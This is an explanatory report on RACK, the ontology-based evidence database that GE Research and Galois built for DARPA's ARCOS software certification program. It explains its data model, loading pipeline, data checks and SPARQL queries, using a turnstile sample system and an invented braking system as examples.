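# The Rapid Assurance Curation Kit (RACK): GE Research's evidence database for DARPA's software certification program

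## What RACK is, why it was built and how it was released

The Rapid Assurance Curation Kit (RACK) is an open-source database for the evidence that developers gather when they need an authority to approve their software. GE Research, the central research arm of General Electric, built it with Galois, a company that develops tools for checking whether critical systems are trustworthy. They built it for the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds experimental technology for the US military. RACK combines requirements, test results, analysis reports, source files and hazard records from many different tools into a single graph. Anyone who has to argue that the system is safe or secure can then query the graph instead of searching through documents.

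### The certification problem

Certification is an authority's decision that a system's software is acceptable for its intended use. The authority bases this decision on evidence, which can be any artifact offered in support, such as a requirement, a test result, an analysis report or a source file. In a large system, the evidence comes from several suppliers. According to the front page of the project's code repository, GE High Assurance's *RACK*, each supplier may use different tools, formats and levels of detail. One might report a separate test for every function in its code, while another reports a single pass for a whole module. A certifier has to decide whether the two reports together cover what the system must do.

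The US Department of Defense still certified software mostly by hand when DARPA took up the problem. DARPA's *Expediting Software Certification for Military Systems, Platforms* (2019) described evaluators "combing through piles of documentation" and warned that the work is slow and costly and can still end in a superficial review. DARPA's program page, *Automated Rapid Certification Of Software*, adds that certification requirements are sometimes vague or badly written. Evaluators then have to interpret them, and because evaluators differ in expertise and bias, their verdicts can vary between evaluations.

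The other half of DARPA's complaint concerns reuse, and hiring more evaluators would not fix it. If a navigation component has passed evaluation in one aircraft and a second aircraft adopts it, certifiers evaluate the component and its evidence again, because they have no principled way to use the first result when judging the new system. DARPA wanted evaluations that compose, so that certifiers could evaluate a component once, use the result as evidence for every system that contains it, and spread the cost across those systems.

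GE Research (2022) estimated that recertifying modest code changes costs $5 million and takes one year. Both figures come from a press release about the company's own DARPA project, with no calculation or named system to support them, so they are best taken as a manufacturer's rough idea of scale. According to the release, small changes might cost so much because a typical aerospace platform contains tens of millions of lines of code, and whoever changes a few of them has to show that the rest still works safely.

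### ARCOS and the team that GE led

DARPA announced the Automated Rapid Certification of Software program (ARCOS) on May 3, 2019. The program aimed to automate the evaluation of evidence so that certifiers could quickly decide whether a system's risk is acceptable. DARPA expected three phases of rising difficulty, covering first a single software module, then a set of interacting modules, and finally a realistic military system.

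DARPA thought the time was right for two reasons. First, the Department of Defense wanted its contractors to move from documents to digital design models as the authoritative description of a system, and software can analyze a model far more easily than prose. Second, several techniques had matured. DARPA's list includes probabilistic model checking (which calculates how likely a design is to behave in a given way), analytics for very large bodies of code, and mathematical proof that an implementation is correct.

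The last item on that list is a set of machine-readable languages for writing assurance cases. An assurance case is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system meets a stated goal, such as safe operation. The argument usually starts from one broad claim, such as "the braking software is acceptably safe", and splits it into narrower claims until each is small enough for a particular test or analysis to support. Kit Siu of GE compared the work to a lawyer's preparation for a big court case. According to *OntoGSN* (2025), a paper on software for managing such arguments, a common weakness is that engineers handle the argument as a separate document from the evidence. If someone reruns a test and it now fails, the argument stays the same.

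DARPA organized ARCOS around this division between evidence and argument. Teams in technical area 1 (TA1) generated evidence, and teams in TA3 built assurance cases and tools to assess how much confidence those cases deserve. GE's team worked in TA2, which covered curation. This meant organizing the evidence, checking its quality, making it easy to retrieve and keeping a record of its provenance (who or what produced each item, when, and from what). *DesCert* (2022), a report by one of the evidence-producing projects, describes how the project loads its results into RACK and identifies RACK as the TA2 framework.

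Because of that position, GE's design choices affected the other teams' work. With a shared database, a TA3 team could learn one way of asking for evidence and use it on the output of every TA1 team. But each TA1 team had to express its results in terms the database could accept, and the people writing the argument would not see any evidence that hadn't been expressed that way.

Siu, a principal engineer at GE Research, led the project with Abha Moitra, a principal scientist in its artificial intelligence group. GE put the value of the whole project at $10.5 million. GE said in a March 2022 release that the team was in its second year, and the contract number, FA8750-20-C-0203, includes the digits for fiscal year 2020. The news site Nextgov nonetheless treated the project as new that month.

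GE had three partners. GE Aviation Systems makes avionics, the electronic systems of aircraft, and one of its engineers worked with Siu on the model that the team planned to demonstrate on a complex aerospace system. At Galois, David Archer led the work on provenance. Archer reasoned that engineers can test a program or prove things about it but can't do the same with a data file, so confidence in the file has to come from where it originated, who handled it and when it was changed. Archer wanted to turn that history into a quantifiable level of confidence. The features listed on the repository's front page include finding out where evidence came from, but not a confidence score.

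The third partner, Guardtime Federal, brought a blockchain product called KSI. In Nextgov's *Software Certification Could Get A Little Simpler Under Evolving DARPA Project*, Siu explained that KSI locks data into a distributed calendar of cryptographic hashes, short codes that change if anyone alters the file. A later reader can recompute a test report's hash and compare it with the registered one. A match proves that nobody has modified the report since it was registered, but not that the report was correct in the first place.

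Siu also described the best case to Nextgov. Engineers would arrive at a test site in the morning, change the software based on the previous day's run, load the evidence into RACK, have RACK generate a report that the changes were safe, and "have approval for flight by lunchtime". That is far shorter than GE's figure of one year, but RACK could provide only part of that speedup. People would still have to produce the new evidence and build the argument, and an authority would have to be willing to approve the flight that quickly. GE's release didn't break the year down by task, so its figures can't be used to estimate how much of the delay better curation would remove.

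### Evidence as a graph

GE High Assurance describes RACK as a semantic triplestore with an ontology behind it. Both terms come from the Semantic Web, a family of standards for publishing data in a form that programs can interpret, and a tiny example covers most of what a reader needs. A triple is one statement of the form subject, property, object. Here are three:

```
Requirement 2    mitigates    Hazard 1
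Test 4           verifies     Requirement 2
Result 9         confirms     Test 4
```

Each line could come from a different supplier and a different tool. They still link up, because Requirement 2 appears in the first and second lines, and Test 4 in the second and third. Together, these links connect a test result to the hazard it bears on. A triplestore is a database that holds such triples, usually many thousands, as a graph in which the items are points and the properties connect them. The links hold only if everyone uses the same identifier for the same thing. If the test tool writes "REQ-002" where the requirements tool writes "Requirement 2", the link is missing until someone reconciles the names.

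The same graph can also hold provenance. *DesCert* lists relations such as "was generated by", which links an item of evidence to the activity that produced it, and "was associated with", which links that activity to a person or tool. Two more triples could record which test run produced Result 9 and who was in charge of that run.

An ontology specifies which kinds of things and properties may occur in the data. Slides on the website of the Science of Security Virtual Organization, SoS-VO (2025), define it as a formal description that gives people a shared understanding of a domain. For the example above, the ontology would contain the classes Hazard, Requirement, Test and Test Result, the property "verifies", and perhaps a rule that every result confirms exactly one test. A rule about how many values a property may or must have is called a cardinality constraint. RACK checks incoming data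 against such rules and the expected data types. GE's team wrote the ontology in SADL, a restricted form of English, which a program compiles into the Web Ontology Language (OWL), the standard format for ontologies.

To get answers out, RACK relies on SPARQL, the standard query language for triplestores. A SPARQL query is a pattern with blanks in it. This one, slightly simplified, asks for every test result that bears on Hazard 1:

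```
SELECT ?result WHERE {
  ?requirement  :mitigates  :Hazard1 .
  ?test         :verifies   ?requirement .
  ?result       :confirms   ?test .
}
```

The words with question marks are the blanks. The database looks for every way to fill them that makes all three lines match stored triples, and with the data above it returns Result 9. A real record would also state whether the test passed. If the records were in separate files, as is conventional, someone would have to open the hazard log, note the requirement numbers, look them up in the test plan and then find the right lines in the test report.

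Queries can also search for what is missing. Siu's first example of a question for RACK was whether parts of the system lack satisfying test cases. Answering it means searching the graph for requirements with no incoming "verifies" link. This may be the most useful question a certifier can ask, since a tired reader of documents overlooks gaps. The results need careful interpretation, because a missing link can mean that nobody wrote the test or that nobody loaded it. Siu's second example was whether the evidence is weak anywhere. To answer that, someone must first decide what counts as weak and express it in properties that the ontology contains.

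GE also calls the linked data in RACK a knowledge graph. The SoS-VO slides quote a stricter definition by Lisa Ehrlinger and Wolfram Wöß, under which a knowledge graph must also apply a reasoner, a program that derives new statements from the stored ones. For example, if the ontology states that every unit test is a test, a reasoner can conclude that a particular unit test belongs in the results of a query for tests, even though nobody recorded it as a test.

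### RACK on GitHub

GE and Galois published the code on GitHub. *GE High Assurance Software*, the GE Research team's overview page there, lists 15 repositories, including a separate one for the turnstile example that accompanies RACK. Another user's copy of the RACK repository has an early version of its front page. About 78 percent of the code in that copy is Python and 14 percent is Prolog, a language for logical rules. The page has a 2021 copyright line and a notice about Log4j, a logging library whose worst security flaw became public in December of that year, so the text probably dates from then or shortly after.

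RACK's front page links to a license without naming it and gives no version numbers or release dates. There was more than one release, since Moitra et al. (2023), in *RACK*, thank their colleague John Interrante for ensuring the quality of each one. This report does not establish the dates or version numbers of the first and latest releases.

GE distributed the software as RACK-in-a-Box, a package that each team downloads and runs on its own machine. It comes as either a container, which bundles a program with the libraries it needs and relies on the host computer for the rest, or a virtual machine, which simulates a whole computer, including the operating system. Both give users a working database on Linux, Windows or macOS without requiring them to assemble its parts.

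The arrangement suited a program in which evidence producers and argument builders worked at the same time. General Electric's *RACK* (2021) explains that teams could test their software against RACK whenever they liked without disturbing anyone else. A TA1 team with half-finished results could send a sample to a TA3 team, which could load it into a private copy and start writing queries. A failed load would spoil only that copy, whereas on a shared server it could have spoiled the data for every team.

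Private copies of RACK can come to hold different data, so two teams can run the same query and get different answers because one of them loaded an extra file. GE's remedy was the ingestion package, a zip file with data and the instructions for loading it. GE Research's *Preparing Your Own Data*, a guide that Paul Cuddihy of GE last edited in April 2022, advises that a good package should depend on nothing outside RACK's base ontology and should include a loading script. Anyone with a fresh RACK-in-a-Box can then load the same data.

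Between 2021 and 2024 GE rewrote the front page, presenting RACK as a rather different product. In 2021 GE introduced it as a "research-grade database" for ARCOS and stressed that it was "not intended to be production-ready software". In the later version, whose copyright line runs to 2024, GE dropped both phrases and called RACK a "vendor agnostic data curation system". It also named commercial and open-source tools that might supply the data: DOORS for requirements, Git for source code, Cameo Teamwork Cloud for models and Jenkins for builds. GE replaced references to TA1 and TA3 teams with "data providers" and "data consumers", and changed the suggested setting for a central cloud copy from an ARCOS evaluation experiment to a product development workflow.

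On the 2024 page, GE no longer denied that RACK was production software, but it did not claim that it was. It also reported no new round of testing and no company using RACK on a live certification. GE was now addressing engineers outside the program, who would care whether RACK works with the tools they already have, although it kept a sentence about making RACK easy "for all ARCOS performers to use". The new text also puts more emphasis on checking data against the ontology, a feature that the 2021 introduction did not mention.

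### The ARCOS Tool Portal

RACK has since become available at a second public site, the ARCOS Tool Portal, which hosts simulators, verification tools and tool suites from across the program. The Institute for Software Integrated Systems (ISIS) at Vanderbilt University, which says it has since been renamed ICONS, announced the launch in *ARCOS Tool Portal Now Open*. The portal was meant to keep the tools, data and lessons of ARCOS accessible. The announcement refers to the program in the past tense, which suggests that DARPA's work on it was over or nearly so.

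The launch announcement has no date, but Vanderbilt ISIS lists it in its news feed three places above an item about a meeting on October 16 and 17, 2025. Newer items are generally at the top, so the portal probably opened after that meeting, though the feed does not show how long after. *New Tool Portal*, a notice by Katie Dey on a website for researchers in cyber-physical systems, describes the portal as DARPA-supported, with open access.

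Vanderbilt ISIS's *Now Available on the ARCOS Tool Portal* invites users to create an account, launch RACK from the portal and follow a tutorial, so newcomers can try a query before installing anything. It also links to the publications and the source code. The announcement credits RACK to Galois and GE Aerospace, the company that General Electric became after its breakup.

It is unclear whether anyone still maintains the code. The portal's notices list no maintainer or current version, and the most recent year on the repository's front page is 2024. An organization that wanted to build its certification process on RACK would have to ask GE Aerospace about its status or be prepared to maintain the code itself.

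## The data model, shown on a turnstile program

RACK comes with a small sample system, a turnstile counter, made up of a few C files for input, output, hardware and the counter itself, plus a test program. In April 2021 the GitHub user kquick (2021) posted a printout of a RACK database containing the turnstile data. The account name matches Kevin Quick, whom GE High Assurance lists as a coauthor of papers on RACK. The printout covers 64 classes of the ontology and 63 records about the turnstile. Some of the records contain mistakes, which help to show what the ontology could and couldn't catch then.

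### Entities, activities and agents

Most items in RACK belong to one of three root classes. An ENTITY is a thing, physical or not, such as a file, a requirement or a test. An ACTIVITY, such as compiling a program, happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An AGENT is responsible for what happened and can be a person, an organization or a tool.

GE took these classes from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the Web. A draft provenance model (W3C, 2012) opens with the same three concepts. *PROV-O* (Lebo, Sahoo and McGuinness, 2013) sets out the ontology version, which became an official recommendation that April.

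As in DesCert's data, wasGeneratedBy links an ENTITY to an ACTIVITY, and wasAssociatedWith links an ACTIVITY to an AGENT. Two more properties stay within a class: wasDerivedFrom links one ENTITY to another, and actedOnBehalfOf links one AGENT to another, so that a compiler's work leads back to the person who ran it. Here is the path from one turnstile source file to the finished program, with the identifiers shortened:

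```
input.c        wasAttributedTo    daniel.russell
input.o        wasDerivedFrom     input.c
input.o        createBy           compile step 9647
gcc 9647       actedOnBehalfOf    kquick
counter.exe    wasDerivedFrom     input.o
```

The compiler, gcc, turned the source file input.c into input.o, machine code that can't yet run by itself. A later compile step combined input.o with seven other files to make counter.exe. The property createBy appears to be a narrower form of wasGeneratedBy for files. Someone who finds a bug in input.c can follow the links forward to every program that contains it, or follow them back from counter.exe to check what went into it.

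Each of these files has an identifier that starts with its hash, so if a developer edits input.c, the new version gets a new identifier. The record for input.o still points to the version that gcc compiled.

The first line of the example mistakenly sets wasAttributedTo to the text "daniel.russell", when the ontology requires it to point to an AGENT. The data does include an AGENT record for kquick, so a query for everything each agent produced would find kquick's compiled files but miss Russell's source code.

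### How an item got into the database

All these links concern how an item came to exist. RACK has a separate property, dataInsertedBy, for how somebody collected the item and put it into the database. GE Research's *05 Preparing Your Own Data* gives the example of a script that extracts requirements from a PDF. In that case, dataInsertedBy points to the extraction, while wasGeneratedBy points to the original work of writing the requirements. The distinction matters when a number in RACK is wrong, because if the script garbled it, the engineers who wrote the requirement aren't at fault, and every other item from the same extraction should be checked.

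GE Research recommends that every item have such a link. The linked activity should have an identifier, a description, an end time and a responsible agent. One item can have several links. For example, a requirement might appear in both the requirements specification and a test procedure, in which case the record should include both extractions.

The turnstile records follow this advice. They all point to one loading activity, which is associated with kquick and has the recommended fields. But the activity is recorded as starting on March 30, 1999, and ending 22 years later, on March 30, 2021, at the same minute and second, presumably because one of the years is wrong. Both values are valid dates, so a check on data types would accept them.

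### The classes for evidence

Below the root classes are the ones that a certifier would recognize. These are the main ones in kquick's printout:

| Class | What it records | Typical properties |
|---|---|---|
| SYSTEM | A logical part of the product | partOf (a larger SYSTEM) |
| REQUIREMENT | Something that a process or artifact must satisfy | governs, satisfies, mitigates |
| HAZARD | A danger to assess for certification | effect, likelihood, severity |
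| TEST | The description of a single test | verifies |
| TEST_RESULT | The outcome of running a test once | confirms, result |
| ANALYSIS | The activity of running an analysis, which creates a report | performedBy |
| DOCUMENT | A plan, report, specification or similar | content, approvalAuthority |
| FILE | A file on a computer | filename, fileHash, satisfies |

Some constraints are tight. A TEST_RESULT, for example, has a single result, which is Passed, Failed or Indeterminate. Others are loose. The ontology lets a requirement mitigate any ENTITY, even a source file, which makes no sense. Loose constraints make it easier for teams with different working methods to fit their data in, but people then have to find the meaningless entries themselves.

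The ontology also has a class for the objectives in certification standards, which are the tasks a developer must show evidence for. kquick's database included 71 objectives from DO-178C, the main guidance for software in civil aircraft. Each objective can link to the activity that satisfied it, so a query could list the objectives that nobody has addressed.

The data model also has a place for the confidence scores that Archer hoped for. Each score consists of three numbers, for belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which should sum to 1. This scheme comes from subjective logic, a way of reasoning that separates evidence against a claim from a lack of evidence. A single probability of 50 percent could mean either that the evidence is evenly split, which is scored as 0.5, 0.5 and 0, or that there is no evidence, which is scored as 0, 0 and 1.

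The rule about the sum appears only in the class's written description. A cardinality constraint can limit how many belief values a score has, but it can't add belief to disbelief. No turnstile record in the printout has a score.

### From a requirement to a test result

To connect a requirement to a verdict, RACK needs a TEST and a TEST_RESULT. The example below starts from EXE-LLR-1, one of the turnstile's low-level requirements, which are detailed enough for a programmer to write code from. The names of the test and its result are invented:

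```
counter.h           satisfies    EXE-LLR-1
CounterTest1        verifies     EXE-LLR-1
CounterTest1-Run1   confirms     CounterTest1
CounterTest1-Run1   result       Passed
```

Only the first line is in kquick's database, where files have "satisfies" links to 11 low-level requirements. Nobody had loaded the requirements themselves, or any tests or results. GE Research mentions a data file called SoftwareUnitTestResult.csv, so the full turnstile example has test results.

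This gap would mislead anyone who ran the query for requirements without tests. The query searches the REQUIREMENT records, so with none loaded it would return an empty list, just as it would for a fully tested system. Before trusting the result, a user has to check that the database contains the requirements.

RACK stores the compiled test program, countertest.exe, as a FILE. Its record lists it as derived only from test.c and test.h, not from any of the counter's own code. The test program may run the counter from outside, or the build tool may have failed to record a link. A certifier would have to ask the developers to find out.

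### SADL, the language of the ontology

GE's team wrote all these classes in SADL. According to the SADL project's history, the language goes back to 2007, when Andy Crapo of GE wanted to use OWL to capture what engineers knew about overhauling equipment. His colleague Mike Graham thought engineers would never be comfortable with Protégé, a standard ontology editor. Crapo then designed SADL so that a domain engineer would immediately understand a snippet of it, and gave every sentence an exact OWL equivalent.

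Crapo (2011), in *Semantic Application Design Language (SADL) (Version 2)*, gives the translation rules. The phrase "is a type of" declares a subclass, and "with a single value of type" limits a property to at most one value. The following declaration is an illustration in that syntax and not part of RACK. It adds a kind of test that applies to one numbered gate:

```
GateTest is a type of TEST,
    described by gateNumber with a single value of type int.
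```

Compiled into OWL, it gives roughly these triples:

```
GateTest      rdf:type           owl:Class
GateTest      rdfs:subClassOf    TEST
gateNumber    rdf:type           owl:DatatypeProperty
gateNumber    rdf:type           owl:FunctionalProperty
gateNumber    rdfs:domain        GateTest
gateNumber    rdfs:range         xsd:int
```

The first two lines make GateTest a class and every GateTest a TEST. The other four concern gateNumber. Its values are plain data rather than links to other items, each item has at most one value, the property belongs to GateTest, and the value is a whole number. An engineer can check the SADL version without knowing what a functional property is.

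OWL treats missing information differently from most databases. If the rule required at least one gate number, a GateTest without one would not be an error under OWL, because the number might exist but not have been recorded. A certifier needs to know about the omission, and RACK's own cardinality check finds it by counting the stored values after loading.

In 2023 GE's team reported that the ontology had about 7,800 lines of SADL, which compiled into 7,400 triples. The 64 nodes in the April 2021 printout are classes, so we can't compare them with the 2023 figures to measure how fast the ontology grew.

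### Changing and extending the ontology

Every team in ARCOS depended on the ontology, so they decided on changes to it together. The Data Model Decision Team met every two weeks, with one representative from each performer team: three teams producing evidence, three building assurance cases, and GE's own. Any member could propose a change. GE's team ran the meetings and made the changes the group agreed on.

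GE's team gave SADL much of the credit for making this work. It said the discussions would have been shallower and the consensus weaker if members had been looking at OWL or database tables. That is plausible, but GE created SADL, and the team did not try the alternatives on the same group.

A team could add its own specialized classes without changing the core. Crapo (2011), in *Semantic Application Design Language (SADL)*, gives an example from geometry in which one model defines Shape, and a second imports it and adds Circle and Rectangle without changing the first. In RACK, a team could put its new classes in an ingestion package with the data that used them. DesCert's team, for instance, extended the ontology for its own evidence.

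A query for a general class also returns members of its subclasses, so other teams' existing queries still find the new items. But a query can use the extra properties a supplier has added only if the person writing it knows about them.

The extension also has to be in the database. kquick's database contains two copies of the same turnstile build. The six compile steps belong to the core class COMPILE in the first copy and to SoftwareIntegration in the second. SoftwareIntegration comes from the turnstile's own development plan and is not among the 64 classes in the printout. Without a statement that SoftwareIntegration is a kind of COMPILE, a query for compile steps would find the six in the first copy and none in the second.

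### Why GE chose an ontology over tables

The obvious alternative was a relational database, which stores each kind of record in a table with fixed columns. GE's team argued that evidence is naturally a graph. Systems contain subsystems, and high-level requirements break down into lower-level ones, to a depth that differs between suppliers. SPARQL can follow such a chain however long it is:

```
?requirement   :satisfies*   :SystemRequirement1 .
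?test          :verifies     ?requirement .
```

The asterisk means "follow this link any number of times, including zero". These two lines find the tests for a system requirement and for everything beneath it, however many layers a supplier uses. The team also argued that subclasses and cardinality constraints fit naturally in an ontology but awkwardly in tables.

Relational databases can do most of this too. SQL, their query language, has had recursive queries since 1999, although they need more code. One advantage of tables is the foreign key, a column that must refer to an existing record. Foreign keys would have kept the text "daniel.russell" and the links to 11 missing requirements out of the turnstile data. By 2022, GE's standard loading templates made a similar check.

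GE's team did not publish a side-by-side trial, so the case for the data model rests on convenience. The extension mechanism is probably the strongest part of that case. It let seven teams with different tools each add classes without breaking the others' queries, which would have been harder with a fixed set of tables.

### What the ontology leaves open

With either design, the data can follow every rule and still be wrong. Six of the turnstile's low-level requirements have names starting with "IN", presumably for input, but in the data the file that satisfies them is hw.h, the hardware header, rather than input.h. This may be a mistake, or it may be correct, since the program might read its sensors in the hardware file. The ontology's rules can't show which is true because they allow any file to satisfy a requirement.

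It is just as hard to express whether evidence is sufficient. In the earlier example, one supplier tests every function and the other reports a single pass for a whole module. RACK can store both suppliers' results as a TEST_RESULT with the value Passed, which makes them easy to find and count together. The certifier must still decide whether the single pass is enough, and the shared label could make the two suppliers' evidence look more alike than it is.

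Judgments of that kind belong in the assurance case. In 2021, RACK's ontology had only six classes for claims, inferences and other parts of an argument, and kquick's database had no records in them. The ontology in *OntoGSN* is devoted to the argument and covers the Goal Structuring Notation, a standard way of drawing assurance cases. In this notation, goals are the claims, strategies describe how a goal breaks down into smaller ones, and solutions point to evidence stored elsewhere. A fourth element, the defeater, records a reason to doubt some part of the argument.

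*OntoGSN* also has 58 rules for drawing conclusions from the state of an argument. For example, if an engineer marks an assumption as invalid, the rules mark every goal that relies on it as invalid too. A valid assumption doesn't automatically make a goal valid. RACK's evidence classes have no equivalent rules, because a failed TEST_RESULT is linked to a test and a requirement but not to a claim that the system is safe.

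Each solution in an *OntoGSN* argument could point to a TEST_RESULT in RACK, and an additional rule could put the solution in doubt when a newer result is Failed. The argument would then reflect changes in its evidence. It could still be unsound, because *OntoGSN* does not check whether the argument's statements are correct. Its developers are still working on it, and revision 1.2.1 dates from January 2026.

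## Loading and querying a military system's evidence

ARCOS tested its tools on evidence from a Department of Defense system far larger than the turnstile. GE's team reported in 2023 that the data filled about 170 CSV files (plain-text tables). The team's latest ingestion package at that time held about 2.5 million triples, and RACK could load a package of that size in under 15 minutes. The package probably held the data from those 170 files, though the team didn't say so outright.

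Over the 15 minutes, RACK loaded roughly 2,800 triples per second or more. That time includes checking data types, finding existing items and linking new ones to them. The developers took the measurement themselves and didn't describe the computer or time another database on the same data, so the figure doesn't show whether RACK is fast compared with similar databases. At that speed, a team could still reload everything several times a day.

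### Extracting items from documents

Requirements may be in DOORS, test procedures in XML files, and results in whatever format the test platform produces, so evidence rarely starts out as a table. GE's team decided early on not to ask the other teams for triples, because it expected that this would take extensive training and debugging and might doom the whole approach. Teams supplied CSV files instead, and GE provided a Python library, the Scraping Toolkit, to help produce them.

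A data provider writes a short script that reads a document and records each item it finds. GE generates the library from the ontology, so it has one "Add" method for each class, with an optional parameter for each property. In outline, a script for a requirements document looks like this:

```
create the evidence file
for each requirement found in the document:
    Add REQUIREMENT (identifier, description)
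    Add REQUIREMENT (identifier, satisfies = parent requirement)
create the ingestion package
```

The script can record facts in whatever order it finds them. If a requirement's text is on page 10 and its link to a parent is in a table on page 300, the last step combines the two.

The script finds only text that matches the patterns its author specified. If it searches for identifiers that start with "SRS-" and someone typed "SRS 12" in the document, that requirement never reaches RACK. The loading process raises an error only if another item links to the missing requirement.

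### From table rows to a graph

RACK loads the CSV files through the Semantics Toolkit (SemTK), which GE had developed earlier for its turbine business. Cuddihy, McHugh and colleagues (2017) report in *SemTK* that GE wanted engineers to query turbine test data themselves, without learning SPARQL, and that this cut the time engineers needed to get the data from days to minutes.

SemTK's basic unit is the nodegroup, a stored representation of part of the graph. A user builds one by dragging classes onto a canvas, and SemTK proposes ways to connect them. For example, if the user adds TEST_RESULT to a canvas that contains REQUIREMENT, SemTK can search the ontology and propose a path through TEST. It typically limits the search to 30 seconds and to paths of at most 10 links.

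SemTK can use the same nodegroup to load data. An ingestion template maps CSV columns to parts of the nodegroup. SemTK then fills in one copy of the nodegroup for each row and adds the resulting triples to the database.

Engineers can design templates by hand, but most of the data in RACK was loaded through standard templates that SemTK generates, one for each class. SemTK's *Ingest by Class Template* gives the rules for naming their columns. A column for a plain value is named after the property, such as "description", while a column for a link combines the link's name with the property that identifies the linked item, as in "satisfies_identifier".

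The standard template looks up the row's own identifier and adds the row's data to the matching item, creating the item if it doesn't exist. If the row links to another item that doesn't already exist, SemTK raises an error and the load stops. This catches typing errors in links, but a typing error in the row's own identifier creates a new item without warning.

SemTK did not always follow these rules. According to an April 27 entry (no year given) in SemTK's *Releases*, the template generator had not matched its documentation, and the developers changed it so that only the main class is created if missing.

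RACK gives each new item a random internal address, so the ARCOS teams had to agree only on identifiers, not on a scheme for constructing addresses.

### Why RACK loads the data twice

A template that requires linked items to exist forces users to load files in a particular order. GE Research recommends working from the top down, with system requirements first, then software requirements, then source code and tests. Ordering the files doesn't help when two items in the same file are linked. GE's own example has a software requirement, Sw-R-1, that satisfies a system requirement, Sys-R-1:

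```
identifier,   satisfies_identifier
Sw-R-1,       Sys-R-1
Sys-R-1,
```

When SemTK processes the first row, Sys-R-1 doesn't exist yet. What happens next depends on how someone designed the template:

| What the template does about the missing Sys-R-1 | Result |
|---|---|
| Raises an error | The load fails |
| Creates it as a REQUIREMENT | Two requirements, correctly linked |
| Creates it as an ENTITY | Two requirements and a stray ENTITY, also with the identifier Sys-R-1 |

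The last case is the dangerous one because the load appears to succeed. If the nodegroup has only the general class ENTITY at the far end of the "satisfies" link, the template creates Sys-R-1 as an ENTITY. The second row then specifies a REQUIREMENT, so SemTK creates another Sys-R-1. Sw-R-1 is linked to the ENTITY, and the REQUIREMENT has nothing beneath it. A query for the tests under the REQUIREMENT would find none, even if Sw-R-1 had passed every test.

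Swapping the rows probably wouldn't help. In the 2017 version of SemTK, all lookups took place in a separate pass before any data went in. RACK's loading scripts therefore usually load each class twice. The first file contains only identifiers:

```
identifier
Sw-R-1
Sys-R-1
```

This creates both requirements. The script then loads the full file, and the lookup for Sys-R-1 finds the right item regardless of the template's design.

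The second pass takes extra time and is unnecessary for a class whose members never link to each other. Standard templates are also often slower than custom ones, which GE's team advised using where links run in a circle. Most users evidently preferred the slower method because they could understand it.

### Ingestion packages

With 170 files, the loading order is too much for anyone to remember. An ingestion package therefore includes a manifest, a text file that lists the steps:

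```
name: "Braking evidence"
steps:
  - model: model-manifest.yaml
  - nodegroups: queries
  - data: data-manifest.yaml
```

These steps load the ontology, then the stored queries and templates, then the data. Each package has its own copy of the ontology, so a user can still load older evidence after the ontology has changed. The random internal addresses differ each time someone loads a package, so saved queries should refer to items by identifier.

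GE Research's 2022 guide recommended clearing the database before each load and then loading the complete set of data. It listed updating existing data as a future feature. If the database isn't cleared, old values can remain alongside new ones. For example, suppose a test result called Run-2 is recorded as Failed, and engineers fix the code, repeat the test and load the new result under the same identifier. The template finds Run-2 and adds Passed to it without removing Failed.

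### Checking the data

RACK first checks data during loading. SemTK rejects badly formatted dates and numbers, as well as links to missing items. It also builds every triple from a nodegroup, so a property can connect only the classes that the ontology allows. Run-2 would still load, because Passed and Failed are both valid values.

The cardinality check comes after the whole dataset is in. RACK can't enforce a minimum halfway through, because the missing value might be in the next file. It could catch an excess earlier, but GE's team considered that inefficient. SemTK instead runs one query for each cardinality rule in the ontology and lists the violations. For Run-2 the list would contain a line like this:

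```
class         property   restriction   limit   subject   actual_cardinality
TEST_RESULT   result     max           1       Run-2     2
```

Queries specific to the field come next. In aviation, GE's team counted the tests that trace to no requirement. Such a test may not break any of the ontology's rules, but either the data is missing a link or the developers tested something that nobody asked for.

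By February 2024, users could also write their own rules. The manual for the RACK command-line program describes a check that uses SHACL, a W3C language for constraints on graph data. For example, a rule could check that every requirement's identifier starts with "SRS_". Users can filter the results by severity (information, warning or violation).

### Merging duplicates

Two records can pass all these checks and still describe the same thing, for instance if one supplier writes "SRS-12" and another writes "SRS12". GE's Entity Resolution Tool searches for such pairs and scores them with rules that users can change. A pair scores high if the identifiers differ only by a hyphen, or if they match and one item's class includes the other's, as with the stray Sys-R-1. SRS_Req1 and SRS_Req2 score low if they come from the same document, since its author presumably meant them to be different.

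The tool suggests matches, and a person decides which to accept. For each accepted pair, RACK stores a SAME_AS record that names one item as primary and the other as secondary. It then builds a copy of the graph that merges each secondary item into its primary. Queries on this copy don't have to allow for duplicates, and the original data stays available to show what each supplier delivered.

If the two items disagree, RACK keeps the primary's data. For example, if the primary result is Passed and the secondary is Failed, the merged copy shows only Passed. The person who approves the match has to choose the primary carefully, or the merge could hide a failure. GE's team did not report how often the tool's suggestions were right or how many duplicates the military dataset contained.

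### Rolling up test results

With the data loaded, a certifier can ask how a whole system did in its tests. Here is a small invented braking system with one failed test:

```
Braking
├─ Controller            partOf Braking
│  └─ Sys-R-1            governs Controller
│     ├─ Sw-R-1          satisfies Sys-R-1
│     │  └─ Test-1       verifies Sw-R-1     Run-1: Passed
│     ├─ Sw-R-2          satisfies Sys-R-1
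│     │  └─ Test-2       verifies Sw-R-2     Run-2: Failed
│     └─ Sw-R-3          satisfies Sys-R-1   (no test)
└─ Pump                  partOf Braking
   └─ Sys-R-2            governs Pump
      └─ Test-3          verifies Sys-R-2    Run-3: Passed
```

The controller has two layers of requirements and the pump has one. A single query can handle both:

```
SELECT DISTINCT ?run ?status WHERE {
  ?run  :confirms? / :verifies? / :satisfies* / :governs? / :partOf*  :Braking .
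  ?run  :result  ?status .
}
```

The slash means "then follow". A question mark after a link means the path may skip it, and an asterisk again allows any number of repetitions. From Run-2, the path goes through Test-2, Sw-R-2, Sys-R-1 and Controller to Braking, so the query returns Run-2 with the status Failed. It also returns Run-1 and Run-3, both Passed.

Because the path can skip links, the same query works from other starting points. It returns only Run-3 if the user replaces Braking with Pump, and Run-1 and Run-2 if the user replaces Braking with Sys-R-1. GE's team published a query like this.

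The query returns a list of results, and someone still has to decide what one failure among three means for the brakes. The list leaves out Sw-R-3 because that requirement has no test and so doesn't match the query's pattern.

GE Research's *Queries Advanced Topics* shows how to find such gaps. The user marks the test, its result and its status as optional, so that every requirement appears whether or not it has them. A MINUS clause then removes the requirements that have a passed test. In the braking system, this leaves three requirements:

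- Sw-R-2, because its test failed.
- Sw-R-3, because it has no test.
- Sys-R-1, because its only tests are attached to the requirements beneath it.

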